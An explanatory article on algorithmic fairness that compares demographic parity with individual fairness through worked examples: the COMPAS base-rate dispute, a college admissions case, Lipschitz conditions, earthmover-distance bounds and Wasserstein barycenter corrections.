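# Demographic parity and individual fairness in machine learning: whether they conflict and how to choose

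## What demographic parity and individual fairness each require

Demographic parity and individual fairness are two standards for judging whether an automated system makes fair decisions about people, such as who gets a loan. Demographic parity requires the system to give the favourable decision to the same share of people in each group, for example women and men, or different ethnic groups. Individual fairness requires the system to treat two people similarly if they are alike for the purpose at hand. Researchers in machine learning, in which programs derive their rules from past data, gave both standards exact mathematical definitions between roughly 2008 and 2012.

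Binns (2020), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, imagines an employer who uses a model to predict which job applicants would make good employees, and interviews those with good enough predictions. The employer finds that men get positive predictions more often than women and non-binary people do, and corrects the model. After the correction, one man misses out on an interview and complains, with evidence that women with very similar qualifications got one. The employer was aiming at demographic parity or something close to it, while the man is appealing to individual fairness. On the face of it, the employer cannot satisfy him without undoing the correction.

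### From features to decisions

Such a system starts with an applicant's features, which are whatever the employer has on record about them, such as years of experience, test results or the wording of a CV. The model converts these features into a score, often a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the chance that the applicant will do well in the job. A threshold then converts the score into a decision. With a threshold of 0.6, only applicants who score above 0.6 get an interview. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) note in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* that raising the threshold lets in fewer people who would do badly but shuts out more who would have done well.

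A risk score describes a group of people with identical features. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) treats these people as indistinguishable to the procedure, even though some will turn out well and others badly. An accurate score of 0.7 means that about seven in ten of them would succeed, but it doesn't show which ones.

A protected group consists of people who share a characteristic, such as sex or race, on which discrimination is a concern. Groups often differ in their base rate, the share of members who have the outcome that the model predicts. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives real figures from Broward County in Florida, for 6,150 criminal defendants with scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. The recorded reoffending rate was 51% among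 the black defendants and 39% among the white ones. (Recorded is the word to hold on to, since a count of new arrests depends partly on whom the police arrest.)

### Demographic parity and its relatives

Demographic parity holds when

P(selected | group A) = P(selected | group B),

where the upright bar means "given membership of". If 100 men and 50 women apply and the employer invites 20 of the men, parity requires 10 invitations for the women. Many papers call the same condition statistical parity. Exact equality is rare in real data, so practitioners work with a tolerance, and Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, accordingly write the condition as a difference between the two rates that comes close to zero.

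The formula doesn't include qualifications or later performance, so an auditor can check it with only the decisions and the group labels. But Hardt and colleagues point out that an employer could satisfy it by choosing strong candidates from one group and unqualified ones from the other, so long as it selects the same percentage of each. This can happen without ill will, because a model with little training data on the second group may pick from it almost at random. Chouldechova considers the measure well suited to employment and admissions, where law or policy may call for proportional selection, but hard to justify for predictions of reoffending.

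Demographic parity is a group fairness measure, one that compares statistics between protected groups. Two other such measures are often discussed alongside it.

Equal calibration requires people with the same score to have the outcome at the same rate in every group. In Chouldechova's notation, P(Y = 1 | S = s, group A) must equal P(Y = 1 | S = s, group B) at every value s, where S is the score and Y = 1 means that a person has the outcome. If 100 men and 40 women score 0.7, and 70 of those men would do well in the job, then 28 of those women should do well.

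Equalised odds, which Hardt and colleagues introduced, requires each group to have the same true positive rate (the share selected among people who would do well) and the same false positive rate (the share selected among people who would not). As a formula, P(selected | Y = y, group A) = P(selected | Y = y, group B), for both y = 1 (would do well) and y = 0 (would not).

A hypothetical example shows how much these requirements can differ. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women would do well. The system invites 80% of those who would do well and 20% of those who would not.

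| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Would do well | 60 | 40 |
| Invited from these | 48 | 32 |
| Would not do well | 40 | 60 |
| Invited from these | 8 | 12 |
| Invited in total | 56 | 44 |
| Share of the invited who would do well | 86% | 73% |

Equalised odds holds exactly, but demographic parity fails because the selection rates are 56% and 44%. Invited men are also more likely than invited women to have the outcome, so equal calibration fails too if one treats the decision as a crude score with two values. Equality in the last row is called predictive parity. It requires that the same share of people above the threshold in each group have the outcome, or P(Y = 1 | selected, group A) = P(Y = 1 | selected, group B).

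No cleverer choice of numbers would have rescued all of this. Chouldechova derives an equation that ties the two error rates to the base rate p and to the share of selected people who have the outcome, PPV:

false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × true positive rate.

If PPV is the same in both groups but p differs, the error rates cannot both match unless there are no false positives. Kleinberg and colleagues prove a similar result for calibrated scores, with perfect prediction and equal base rates as the only exceptions. This explains a public dispute over COMPAS. The news organisation ProPublica reported that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be labelled high-risk. Northpointe, the maker, replied that defendants labelled high-risk reoffended at the same rate in both groups. Both were right about the data, and with base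 rates of 51% and 39%, some imbalance of the kind ProPublica found was inevitable.

### Individual fairness

All the measures so far are averages, so they can look good even when some individuals are treated badly. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) describes firms that interview enough minority candidates to satisfy auditors but take little care to pick the strongest ones. A malicious firm could have the same selection rates while deliberately choosing weak minority candidates, to have an excuse for discriminating later.

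Their alternative starts from the principle that people who are similar with respect to a task should receive similar treatment. Making this precise requires a similarity metric d, which gives each pair of people x and y a distance from 0 (fully alike) to 1 (as different as possible). The metric depends on the task, so two people may be close as candidates for a nursing job but far apart as candidates for a translation job. Dwork and colleagues expect a regulator or a civil rights organisation to set or propose a metric that is public and open to revision, though they concede that finding a suitable one is among the hardest parts of their approach.

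The other ingredient is the decision procedure, M. It assigns each person a set of probabilities, one for each possible outcome, and a second distance, D, measures how far two such sets differ. The requirement is then

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

for every pair of people. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition, their general name for a limit on how fast an output may change as the input changes. Where the only outcomes are an interview and a rejection, D (in the simpler of the two versions that Dwork and colleagues offer) is just the gap between the two people's chances of an interview. So two people's chances may differ by no more than the people themselves do.

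Suppose the metric for a job is the difference between two applicants' marks in a skills test out of 100, divided by 100. Applicants with 82 and 78 marks are 0.04 apart. If their chances of an interview are 0.63 and 0.60, the gap is 0.03, so the pair satisfies the condition. Now suppose the man in Binns's case has 82 marks and one of the women who got an interview has 80, which puts them 0.02 apart. A model with an ordinary threshold gives him a chance of 0 and her a chance of 1, a gap fifty times what the condition allows. His complaint is therefore sound on this metric, which takes test marks at face value.

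The example also shows why M has to assign probabilities. If every decision were fixed in advance, two people's chances could differ only by 0 or 1, so any two people less than 1 apart would have to get the same decision. In the skills test, that covers every pair except someone with no marks and someone with full marks, so the employer would have to invite everybody or nobody, or very nearly. Probabilities let the treatment change by degrees. An employer who set each applicant's chance of an interview at their mark divided by 100 would meet the condition exactly, giving the man a chance of 0.82 and the woman 0.80.

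The drawback is that the decision becomes a lottery. Two applicants with identical marks would have the same chance of an interview, but one might get it and the other might not. Binns's plain-language summary, in which sufficiently similar people should receive the same outcome, is therefore stricter about actual decisions than the formal definition. A rejected applicant who wanted to show a breach would have to compare chances, which a single pair of results does not reveal.

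Many later papers relax the condition by requiring only that D be at most a constant L times d. In the skills test, L = 10 would let the chance of an interview rise from 0 to 1 over ten marks, which is closer to how employers behave.

The condition forbids treating similar people very differently, but it allows an employer to treat very different people alike. For example, giving everyone a 30% chance satisfies it under any metric. Dwork and colleagues therefore combine it with a loss function, which measures how bad each decision about each person is for the decision-maker, and look for the procedure with the lowest expected loss among those that meet the condition. This is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently.

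### Where the measures came from

Formal definitions of fairness are older than machine learning and, as Binns acknowledges, appeared in research on educational and employment testing. In computing, work on fairness began as discrimination-aware data mining. In *Discrimination-aware data mining*, Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2008) studied how rules that software extracts from a database, such as rules for approving credit, can discriminate, and tried their analysis on a German credit dataset. *Building classifiers with independency constraints* (2009) posed the problem that parity still poses, which is to find an accurate model whose predictions are statistically independent of a given two-valued attribute, such as sex. In 2010 Toon Calders and Sicco Verwer adapted naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, to this problem in three ways. Their paper later won a Test of Time Award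 (TU Delft, *Test of Time Award for CYS paper*, 2020).

*Fairness Through Awareness*, which circulated in November 2011 and appeared at a conference in 2012, introduced individual fairness. Online advertising prompted the work. Dwork and colleagues had read in The Wall Street Journal about a tracking network that used people's browsing and shopping to sort a website's visitors into 66 market segments, so that a credit card company could decide which cards to show them. They worried that such sorting would steer members of minorities towards worse offers.

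### Why leaving out the protected attribute secures neither

Hardt and colleagues reject fairness through unawareness, in which an employer, for example, deletes sex and race from the data. Their reason is redundant encodings, which are other features that can be used to predict the missing attribute. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) quotes the standard account by Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, in which membership of a protected class "happens to be encoded in other data". A single feature, such as a first name on a CV, may be enough, but often it takes a combination. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives browsing history as an example of such a combination.

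Language models can often infer protected attributes from other details in a résumé. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 neutral résumés for jobs in Singapore and produced 4,000 variants, without names, that differed only in languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. The models they tested for recovery inferred gender with F1 scores (a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect) between 0.911 and 0.980. They did as well or better on ethnicity, mostly because of the languages; without those, one model's score for ethnicity fell from 0.972 to 0.130. But models can also infer background when the language entries are identical. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) gave all 620 of their Australian résumés the same language entry, and nine models still identified the intended ethnic or cultural background about three times in four from the remaining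 prose. With the faintest cues, the rate ranged from 0.086 to 0.690, depending on the model. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) studied German, whose grammar marks gender, and found that gender could be inferred from AI-written résumés even after anonymisation and gender-neutral rewording.

It is less settled whether a model that can recover the attribute also uses it. Tan and colleagues found that résumés with markers of Chinese and Caucasian men fared better. Chen and Xiao detected no effect on screening and put any common difference in suitability scores below 0.13 points out of 100, but they add that their screening tests were too coarse to pick up faint effects.

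Removing the column for sex does not ensure demographic parity. If the remaining features differ between the groups, so will the scores and, in general, the selection rates. A parity constraint applies to the decisions instead of the features. As Dwork and colleagues observe, once both groups have the same chance of each decision, no one can infer a person's group from the decision alone, however much the features reveal about it.

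Deleting the record of sex doesn't guarantee individual fairness either. Suppose two applicants have the same marks and experience, but one plays netball and the other rugby. The metric sensibly ignores sport, so their distance is 0. A model that has learned a link between rugby and past hiring will still give them different scores, even without a record of sex. The employer could remove every feature that correlates with sex, but Barocas and Selbst warn that this often discards criteria that are relevant to the decision and justifiable.

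Ignoring group membership can cause avoidable errors. Dwork and colleagues imagine a minority whose most talented students go into science and engineering and whose less talented students go into finance, while the majority does the reverse. An organisation that wants talent, and knows only the majority's habits, recruits from finance. It may well hire the right proportion from each group, but it will hire the minority's less talented students. It would have to know each candidate's group to see that a minority engineer resembles a majority financier in talent.

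## Why equal selection rates and similar treatment come apart

Demographic parity and individual fairness can conflict even when a college selects applicants using a single test score. Suppose the college has 60 places and 200 applicants, 100 each from groups A and B, and knows only each applicant's score and group. Each applicant in group B scored 100 points higher than the applicant with the same rank in group A.

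| Score | Applicants (A / B) | Admitted by one rule for all (A / B) | Admitted under parity (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1600 | 0 / 10 | 0 / 10 | 0 / 10 |
| 1500 | 10 / 20 | 10 / 20 | 10 / 20 |
| 1400 | 20 / 30 | 8 / 12 | 20 / 0 |
| 1300 | 30 / 40 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 1200 | 40 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Total | 100 / 100 | 18 / 42 | 30 / 30 |

The college could apply one rule to everybody. It would admit everyone who scored 1500 or higher, which fills 40 places, and draw lots for the other 20 among the 50 people who scored 1400. Each of the 50 would have a 40% chance, so on average the lottery would admit 8 people from group A and 12 from group B. Overall, the college would then admit an average of 18% of group A and 42% of group B.

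With 60 places, demographic parity means admitting 30 applicants from each group. If the college takes the best 30 from each, its cut-off is 1400 for A and 1500 for B. Of the applicants who scored 1400, it admits all 20 from A and rejects all 30 from B.

To check both rules against individual fairness, let the distance between two applicants be the difference in their scores divided by 400, the full range. Under the common rule, the chance of a place is 0 at 1300, 0.4 at 1400 and 1 at 1500. The largest increase is 0.6 over a distance of 0.25, which violates the strict Lipschitz condition but satisfies the relaxed version with L = 2.4. Under parity, an applicant from A and one from B who both scored 1400 are at distance 0, but their chances differ by 1. No value of L allows this, because L × 0 is 0.

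Parity doesn't change the scores of the admitted class here. With or without it, the college admits ten people at 1600, thirty at 1500 and twenty at 1400, with an average of 1483. None of the 30 refused applicants from B scored higher than anyone admitted, though some people admitted from A had the same score as them. Binns mentions a rival version of individual fairness on which a less qualified person must not be preferred to a more qualified one, and the parity rule passes that test here. It would fail with 80 places, because the college would need 40 people from each group and would admit ten applicants from A at 1300 while refusing twenty from B at 1400.

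### The lottery

The college can meet both demands by giving every applicant a 30% chance of admission. It can then expect to admit 30 students from each group, and no two applicants' chances differ. But the average score of admitted students falls to about 1350, because someone with 1200 is as likely to get in as someone with 1600.

The college has no better way out, provided that a higher score never lowers anyone's chance. Individual fairness on this metric gives everyone with the same score the same chance, whatever their group. Write p(1400) for the chance at 1400, and so on. Group B's selection rate minus group A's is then

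0.4 × [p(1300) − p(1200)] + 0.3 × [p(1400) − p(1300)] + 0.2 × [p(1500) − p(1400)] + 0.1 × [p(1600) − p(1500)].

None of the four terms can be negative, so the sum is zero only if each term is zero. The chance of admission is then the same at every score, and with 60 places for 200 people, it must be 30%. Without a fixed number of places, the college could also admit everybody or nobody.

### The general argument

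Benítez-Peña and colleagues give an argument that doesn't depend on particular numbers. Take a model that is already trained, and let Ŷ be its score for a person and S the person's group. A correction T turns the old score into a new one and may use the group to do so. Among all the corrections that make the new scores statistically independent of group, choose the one that changes the old scores least, measured by the average squared change:

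minimise E[(Ŷ − T(Ŷ, S))²], subject to T(Ŷ, S) being independent of S.

Suppose the old scores depend on group. If the correction T did not use the group S, it would give people with equal old scores equal new ones, and the difference between the groups would generally remain. T therefore has to use S, so T(ŷ, A) ≠ T(ŷ, B) at some score ŷ. Two people with that score, one from each group, are at distance 0 but get different results, so the Lipschitz condition fails for every L.

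In the college, the least disruptive correction pairs applicants from A and B who hold the same rank in their own groups and gives both the average of their two scores. This adds 50 points to everyone in A and takes 50 from everyone in B. A score of 1400 becomes 1450 for an applicant from A and 1350 for one from B, and a single cut-off at 1450 on the new scores admits the same 60 people as the parity rule. Xu and Strohmer (2024), in *On the (In)compatibility Between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness*, describe the same procedure for the predicted grades of male and female students. They observe that it still treats similar people similarly if "similar" means holding the same rank within one's own group.

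They also prove a stricter version of the argument for scores that vary continuously. If the original scores depend on group, the best correction breaks the Lipschitz condition for every L, and so does any partial correction along the best trade-off between parity and accuracy. In the college example, a halfway correction would turn the two scores of 1400 into 1425 and 1375. This gap is smaller than the one full correction creates, but the condition allows no gap at all because the distance between the two applicants is still 0.

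Adding randomness to the corrected scores doesn't help either. If the noise averages zero, the gap between the two applicants' expected scores stays the same. If the noise follows the same distribution for both applicants, their final scores still have different distributions.

How much individual fairness falls depends on how much the groups differ. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) describes an experiment by Zhou on Adult, a standard dataset for predicting income, with a method that alters the data to bring the groups closer to parity. Individual fairness fell more when the groups were initially further apart, especially when their averages differed and not just their spread. The college's two groups also differ in their averages.

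### What the argument assumes

The distance of 0 comes from a metric that compares raw scores. If the college believed that a 1400 from group A reflected as much ability as a 1500 from group B, it could adjust the scores by group, and the two applicants with 1400 would no longer count as alike. Binns replies that the conflict is only apparent, because it comes from unstated assumptions of this sort.

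The argument also works only if some people in A have the same score as some people in B. If everyone in A had scored below everyone in B, no pair from different groups would be at distance 0, and some value of L, possibly a very large one, would satisfy the relaxed condition. Xu and Strohmer exclude this case by requiring a correction that works for every possible score in every group, including the scores of people who have not applied yet. This requirement seems reasonable for a system that will keep making decisions.

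A further assumption is that the correction can use group membership. An employer might hope to avoid the conflict by using sex to train the model but withholding it when the model makes decisions. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) tested a published method of this type on 2,000 simulated job applicants. The men had about 11 years of experience on average and the women 5. The women also had longer hair, but past hiring had depended only on experience.

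The method nearly equalised the two hiring rates by favouring long hair. As a result, several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience missed out on jobs they would have got without the correction, and some long-haired men with too little experience benefited.

Hair length is an artificial example, but the effect also appeared in the records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme at a large American university. Men and women had nearly equal admission rates, so Lipton and colleagues introduced a bias against women by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. They then trained a model on the altered records, with and without the correction. In the test data, the correction changed 43 students from admitted to rejected. Five of them were women whose other features resembled the men's. The correction was meant to help women, but it harmed these five,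 even though the other features predicted sex only slightly better than guessing.

Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, explain why a better algorithm would not fix this. They show for two groups that the most accurate parity prediction without access to group depends on the outcome expected from a person's features and on an estimate of the person's group from those features. This prediction may not keep people from the same group in order of merit, although the most accurate parity prediction with access to group does.

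So a rule that cannot use group directly may give identical records identical results, but it can still treat people differently because of features unrelated to the task. On a metric that counts only experience, two women with the same experience and different hair are at distance 0, yet the correction gives them different results. The college has only scores, so if it cannot use group, its only remaining option is the lottery.

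### Why a useful rule needs two cut-offs

A useless rule can easily satisfy both demographic parity and individual fairness. Xu and Strohmer therefore exclude constant scores and pure lotteries, adding that a lottery is arguably unfair itself because it ignores qualifications. Requiring the rule to be as accurate as parity allows largely determines its form.

Lipton and colleagues show that the most accurate rule with equal selection rates has a separate cut-off for each group, even when the number of places is fixed. They build on *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017), which had established the result for exact parity. This is because, however many people a college takes from a group, it does best to take those with the highest chance of success, which means using a cut-off within that group.

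The college can therefore best close the gap in selection rates by starting with the common rule and swapping the lowest-scoring applicants it admitted from B for the highest-scoring applicants it refused from A. In the example, swapping twelve applicants from B at 1400 for twelve from A at 1400 raises A's rate from 18% to 30% and lowers B's from 42% to 30%. When the groups' cut-offs differ, applicants who score between them are admitted or refused according to their group, which violates individual fairness.

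*Fairness vs Performance* (2026) extends the result to every rule that makes the best compromise between usefulness and a measure of group fairness. Each such rule has a cut-off for each group, but under certain conditions the best rule for a group selects the people below the cut-off instead of those above it. So for some measures of group fairness, requiring a rule to be useful doesn't guarantee that it selects the strongest members of each group.

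### What parity permits on its own

Dwork and colleagues argue against resolving the conflict by keeping parity and dropping individual fairness. They give three cases in which selection rates are equal but individuals are plainly treated badly.

In one case, called reduced utility, an organisation recruits from finance although the minority's most talented students went into engineering. The organisation loses as much from this as the engineers do.

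In the self-fulfilling prophecy, a firm picks poor candidates from a minority and later uses their record to argue against hiring from that group. *A Framework for Fairer Machine Learning in Organizations* (2020) gives the example of a company that selects men rigorously and women indiscriminately, hiring 35% of each. If the college drew lots for group A's 30 places and gave group B's to its top scorers, parity would hold, but the average score would be 1300 among its students from A and 1533 among those from B. If grades follow scores, next year's committee could use them to argue against admitting so many from A.

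Xu and Strohmer reply that these two cases are much less convincing if the rule must also be useful, because a college that wants high scores will select carefully from both groups. They claim this is only a partial remedy, and the example supports them. When the college selects the best 30 from each group, the students from A average 1433, which is much better than 1300 but still 100 points below those from B. Careful selection removes the arbitrary part of the bad record, but a committee that compares only averages would still find a gap, and it would be larger than the gap of about 40 points under the common rule.

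The third case is subset targeting. Equal rates for a whole group don't determine which of its members are selected, so a seller can choose which part of the group to reach. *This Thing Called Fairness* (2019) describes an advertisement that equal shares of white and minority internet users see. The white users who see it are interested in the product or qualified for it, while the minority users who see it are not interested or cannot afford it, so hardly anyone from the minority will benefit.

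Dwork and colleagues also show how a seller could use parity for one group to hide the exclusion of a smaller group inside it. Suppose one in ten HIV-positive people has AIDS, and an advertising network puts everyone with AIDS into one category, along with one in ten HIV-negative people. HIV-positive and HIV-negative people are then equally likely to be in the category, so parity holds between them. A seller who refuses to deal with that category excludes everyone with AIDS and loses a tenth of its HIV-negative customers.

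Equal selection rates can also coexist with unequal treatment where protected groups overlap. Suppose 100 black men, 100 black women, 100 white men and 100 white women apply, and 60 black men and 60 white women are selected. The selection rate is 30% for each race and each sex, but no black woman is selected. Binns reports that researchers call this fairness gerrymandering. The obvious remedy is to check every combination of characteristics, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A model that must equalise selection rates across all of them may also fit chance patterns in its training data.

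### What similar treatment permits on its own

The Lipschitz condition prevents much of this. It applies to every pair of people, so a college that admits group B applicants who score 1500 must give group A applicants with that score the same chance, and cannot fill A's places with weaker candidates. It also rules out what Dwork and colleagues call reverse tokenism, in which a bank refuses one obviously well-qualified majority applicant so that it can cite the refusal whenever a minority applicant complains. Selection rates would be a poor way to detect this, because one refusal barely changes them.

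But the condition only protects people from being treated differently from those the metric places close to them. The college's common rule meets the condition with L = 2.4, yet it admits 18% of one group and 42% of the other. Benítez-Peña and colleagues warn that if the scores reflect the effects of past discrimination, a rule that treats similar scores similarly will pass those effects on.

Dwork and colleagues' loan advertisement example shows how far this can go when a seller is hostile. The minority makes up a tenth of the population, so suppose there are 100 people from the minority and 900 from the majority. The metric is based on credit scores and divides people into two clusters. People within a cluster are very close to one another, and the clusters are very far apart.

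| | Minority | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Lower credit cluster | 90 | 90 |
| Higher credit cluster | 10 | 810 |

A lender advertises a loan on good terms to the higher cluster and a loan on worse terms to the lower cluster. The Lipschitz condition holds because the lender treats everyone the same as the people close to them. The practice also looks fair, because people better able to repay see the better offer.

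Now suppose the lender wants to drive away the minority. It replaces the advertisement for the lower cluster with a message so unpleasant that nobody who sees it will do business with the firm. It loses 90 of the 100 people in the minority and only 90 of the 900 in the majority. The condition still holds, because any two people who are close on the metric see the same thing, whichever group they belong to. Dwork and colleagues prove that how differently the condition allows groups to be treated depends on how far apart they are on the metric, and here they are far apart.

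Parity would stop the lender, but combining it with the Lipschitz condition leaves only the trivial solutions. Suppose the people within each cluster are identical, and let p be the chance of seeing the better advertisement in the lower cluster and q the chance in the higher one. The minority's overall chance is 0.9p + 0.1q and the majority's is 0.1p + 0.9q, which are equal only if p = q. The lender would have to show everyone the better advertisement, show everyone the worse one, or use the same lottery for everyone. It could not match loan terms to borrowers' ability to repay in any of these cases.

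## When both requirements can hold at once

If the lender's two groups had been close together on the metric, the Lipschitz condition alone would have kept their treatment similar. Dwork and colleagues worked out how similar, using a measure of the distance between whole groups.

### The earthmover distance

A similarity metric compares one person with another. To compare groups, picture each group's scores as a heap of sand, with more sand where more people scored. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) explains the earthmover distance in these terms. The metric gives the cost of carrying one unit of sand from one place to another, and the earthmover distance is the cost of the cheapest plan that turns the first heap into the second:

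d_EM(A, B) = the smallest possible value of Σ h(x, y) × d(x, y),

where h(x, y) is the share of the sand that the plan carries from x to y. The plan has to use up group A's heap and end with exactly group B's. Many papers call this the Wasserstein distance.

In the college, every applicant in B scored 100 points more than the applicant with the same rank in A, so one plan raises everyone in A by 100 points. The metric divides score gaps by 400, so the cost is 100/400 = 0.25. Another plan leaves 60 people from A where they are and spreads the 40 who scored 1200 over the four higher scores, ten to each. This also averages 100 points per person, so the cost is the same. No plan can have a lower cost, because B's average score is 100 points above A's. Matching A's highest scorers with B's lowest, and so on down the list, has a higher cost of 0.45, because the matched scores differ by 180 points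 on average.

The lender's two groups were much further apart. Matching them would require moving 80% of the minority's distribution from the lower credit cluster to the higher one. If the clusters are at distance 1, the earthmover distance is 0.8.

### The largest gap that similar treatment allows

Take all the rules that satisfy the strict Lipschitz condition, and look for the one with the largest difference in selection rates between two groups. Dwork and colleagues prove that this difference is at most the earthmover distance between the groups. If no two people are more than 1 apart, it is exactly the earthmover distance. (They assume that the metric obeys the triangle inequality, so that a detour through a third person is never shorter than the direct route.)

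The upper limit has a short proof. Any plan for moving A onto B amounts to a list of pairs, with x from A and y from B. The difference between the selection rates is the average difference between the chances of the two people in a pair, and the Lipschitz condition limits each of those differences to the distance between the two people. So

rate(B) − rate(A) = average of [p(y) − p(x)] ≤ average of d(x, y).

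The right-hand side is the cost of the plan. The argument works for every plan, so the lowest-cost plan gives the tightest limit. Mathematicians call such a plan a coupling.

Linear programming duality shows that some rule reaches the limit. Choosing everyone's chances to make the gap as large as possible, while keeping p(x) − p(y) ≤ d(x, y) for every pair, is a linear program. Every linear program that maximises something has a dual that minimises something, and here the two have the same optimal value. The dual is the problem of moving the sand with the smallest total distance, weighted by the amount moved.

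If each group's distribution is a heap of sand and p(x) is the price of sand at x, the gap in selection rates is the difference in value between the two heaps. The Lipschitz condition keeps the prices in any two places from differing by more than the cost of carrying sand between them. The largest gap this condition allows equals the lowest total cost of moving the sand from one heap to form the other.

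Unlike prices, chances cannot exceed 1. Dwork and colleagues first ignore this maximum, then lower all the chances by the same amount until the smallest is 0, which leaves the gap unchanged. If no distance exceeds 1, no chance can now exceed 1. With larger distances, the gap may be unable to reach the limit, since two people who are 3 apart cannot have chances that differ by 3.

The upper limit also holds for systems with more than two outcomes, such as the tracking network that sorted visitors into 66 market segments. For any set of segments, two groups' chances of landing in it differ by at most the earthmover distance. Dwork and colleagues also define a version of the Lipschitz condition that compares two people's chances by their ratio. Dwork and colleagues show that the same upper limit applies to this version, but do not determine exactly how large the gap can become.

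### The limit in the college example

Suppose the college raises the chance of admission steadily with the score, using p = (score − 1200)/400. Two applicants' chances then differ by exactly the distance between them, which is the most the strict condition allows.

| Score | Chance of a place | Expected admissions from A | Expected admissions from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1600 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| 1500 | 0.75 | 7.5 | 15 |
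| 1400 | 0.5 | 10 | 15 |
| 1300 | 0.25 | 7.5 | 10 |
| 1200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 25 | 50 |

The selection rates are 25% and 50%, so the gap equals the earthmover distance of 0.25. This rule fills 75 places on average, too many for a college with only 60. With 60 places, a Lipschitz rule can produce a gap of at most 21.25 percentage points, which is below the theorem's limit of 25.

A hard cut-off at 1400 would admit 30% of A and 60% of B. This gap of 30 points is above the limit, so the cut-off must violate the strict condition. For example, applicants with 1300 and 1400 are 0.25 apart, but their chances of admission differ by 1. An auditor could detect the violation from the two score distributions and the two selection rates alone, without comparing pairs of applicants. The test can also miss violations. A cut-off at 1500 would admit 10% of A and 30% of B, a gap within the limit, although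 the chances of applicants with neighbouring scores on either side of it would still differ by 1.

The theorem covers any two sets of people, which makes it useful where protected groups overlap. In the earlier example of fairness gerrymandering, the rule selected none of the 100 black women and 40% of the other applicants. A rule that met the strict condition could have produced that result only if black women were at least 0.4 away from everyone else on the metric. This protection applies even if no one lists the combinations of race and sex in advance.

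If the condition is loosened so that two people's chances may differ by L times their distance, the limit on the gap between the groups' selection rates also becomes L times as large. For example, if B's scores were only 10 points higher than A's, an earthmover distance of 0.025, the strict condition would keep the selection rates within 2.5 percentage points, but with L = 10 they could be 25 percentage points apart. The theorem therefore gives little assurance of parity to an employer whose rule rises steeply around a cut-off, unless the groups are almost identical.

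*Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* summarises the result by stating that individual fairness implies group fairness if and only if the distance between the groups is small. The "only if" means only that when the distance is large, some Lipschitz rule has a large gap. Others may have none, as the lottery shows. *Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models* (2020) uses the "if" direction, in which every Lipschitz rule comes near to parity when the two groups are close.

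### The most accurate way to reach parity

In a 2024 paper, since revised, Xu and Strohmer ask whether the most accurate way of correcting a trained model's scores to achieve parity also satisfies individual fairness.

They treat parity as the purpose of the correction and individual fairness as a limit on it, because leaving every score alone would already satisfy individual fairness perfectly. Only the model's scores are available at this stage, so those scores have to serve as the measure of who is similar to whom. They call the two requirements compatible if adding the individual fairness limit does not change which correction is best.

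The best correction gives every group the same distribution of scores, the Wasserstein barycenter, which is an average of the groups' own distributions. The ordinary average of some numbers is the point with the smallest total squared distance from them. Likewise, the barycenter is the distribution with the smallest average squared distance from the groups' distributions. The distance here is W₂, a variant of the earthmover distance that squares each movement before averaging and takes the square root at the end, so it penalises a few long moves more than many short ones.

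When each person has a single score, the rank-by-rank averaging described earlier produces the barycenter. In the college example, the barycenter has 10% of applicants at 1550, 20% at 1450, 30% at 1350 and 40% at 1250, with each score midway between the two groups' scores at the same rank.

Xu and Strohmer (2022), in *Fair Data Representation for Machine Learning at the Pareto Frontier*, give a smaller example, with scores of 1 and 4 in one group and 2 and 3 in the other. Matching low with low and high with high produces shared scores of 1.5 and 3.5, and everyone moves by half a point. Matching 1 with 3 and 4 with 2 would also give the groups equal scores, but everyone would move by a full point. The two groups started with the same average, but the correction was still necessary because parity in scores requires the whole distributions to match, including their spread.

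If the groups differ in size, the barycenter lies closer to the larger one. Suppose A made up a fifth of the college's applicants. A's scores would rise by 80 points and B's would fall by 20. An applicant from A and one from B with equal original scores would still end up 100 points apart.

The 2022 paper also gives the exact price of parity. If the original scores are the best possible predictions, then

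squared error with parity = squared error without parity + average squared distance from the groups to the barycenter.

*Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) gives the same increase in mean squared error. In the college, this increase is 50² = 2,500. Suppose the scores predict results in a later exam, marked on the same scale, with a typical (root-mean-square) error of 120 points. The mean squared error then rises from 14,400 to 16,900, so the typical error rises to 130 points. *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity* (2026) extends the barycenter approach to other measures of error.

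### Stopping part of the way

A college that found this price too high could make a partial correction. The Pareto frontier is the set of best compromises, from which one can reduce the difference between groups only by accepting more error, and the reverse. For squared error and W₂, Xu and Strohmer prove that every best compromise moves all scores the same fraction t of the way to their fully corrected values:

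new score = (1 − t) × old score + t × fully corrected score.

With t = 0 nothing changes, and with t = 1 the groups reach parity. In the college, the halfway correction removes half of the difference between the groups but adds only 625 to the squared error, a quarter of what full parity adds. Early steps towards parity therefore add less error than later steps of the same size. In the exam example, the typical error would be about 122.6 points after the halfway correction, compared with 120 before it and 130 at full parity.

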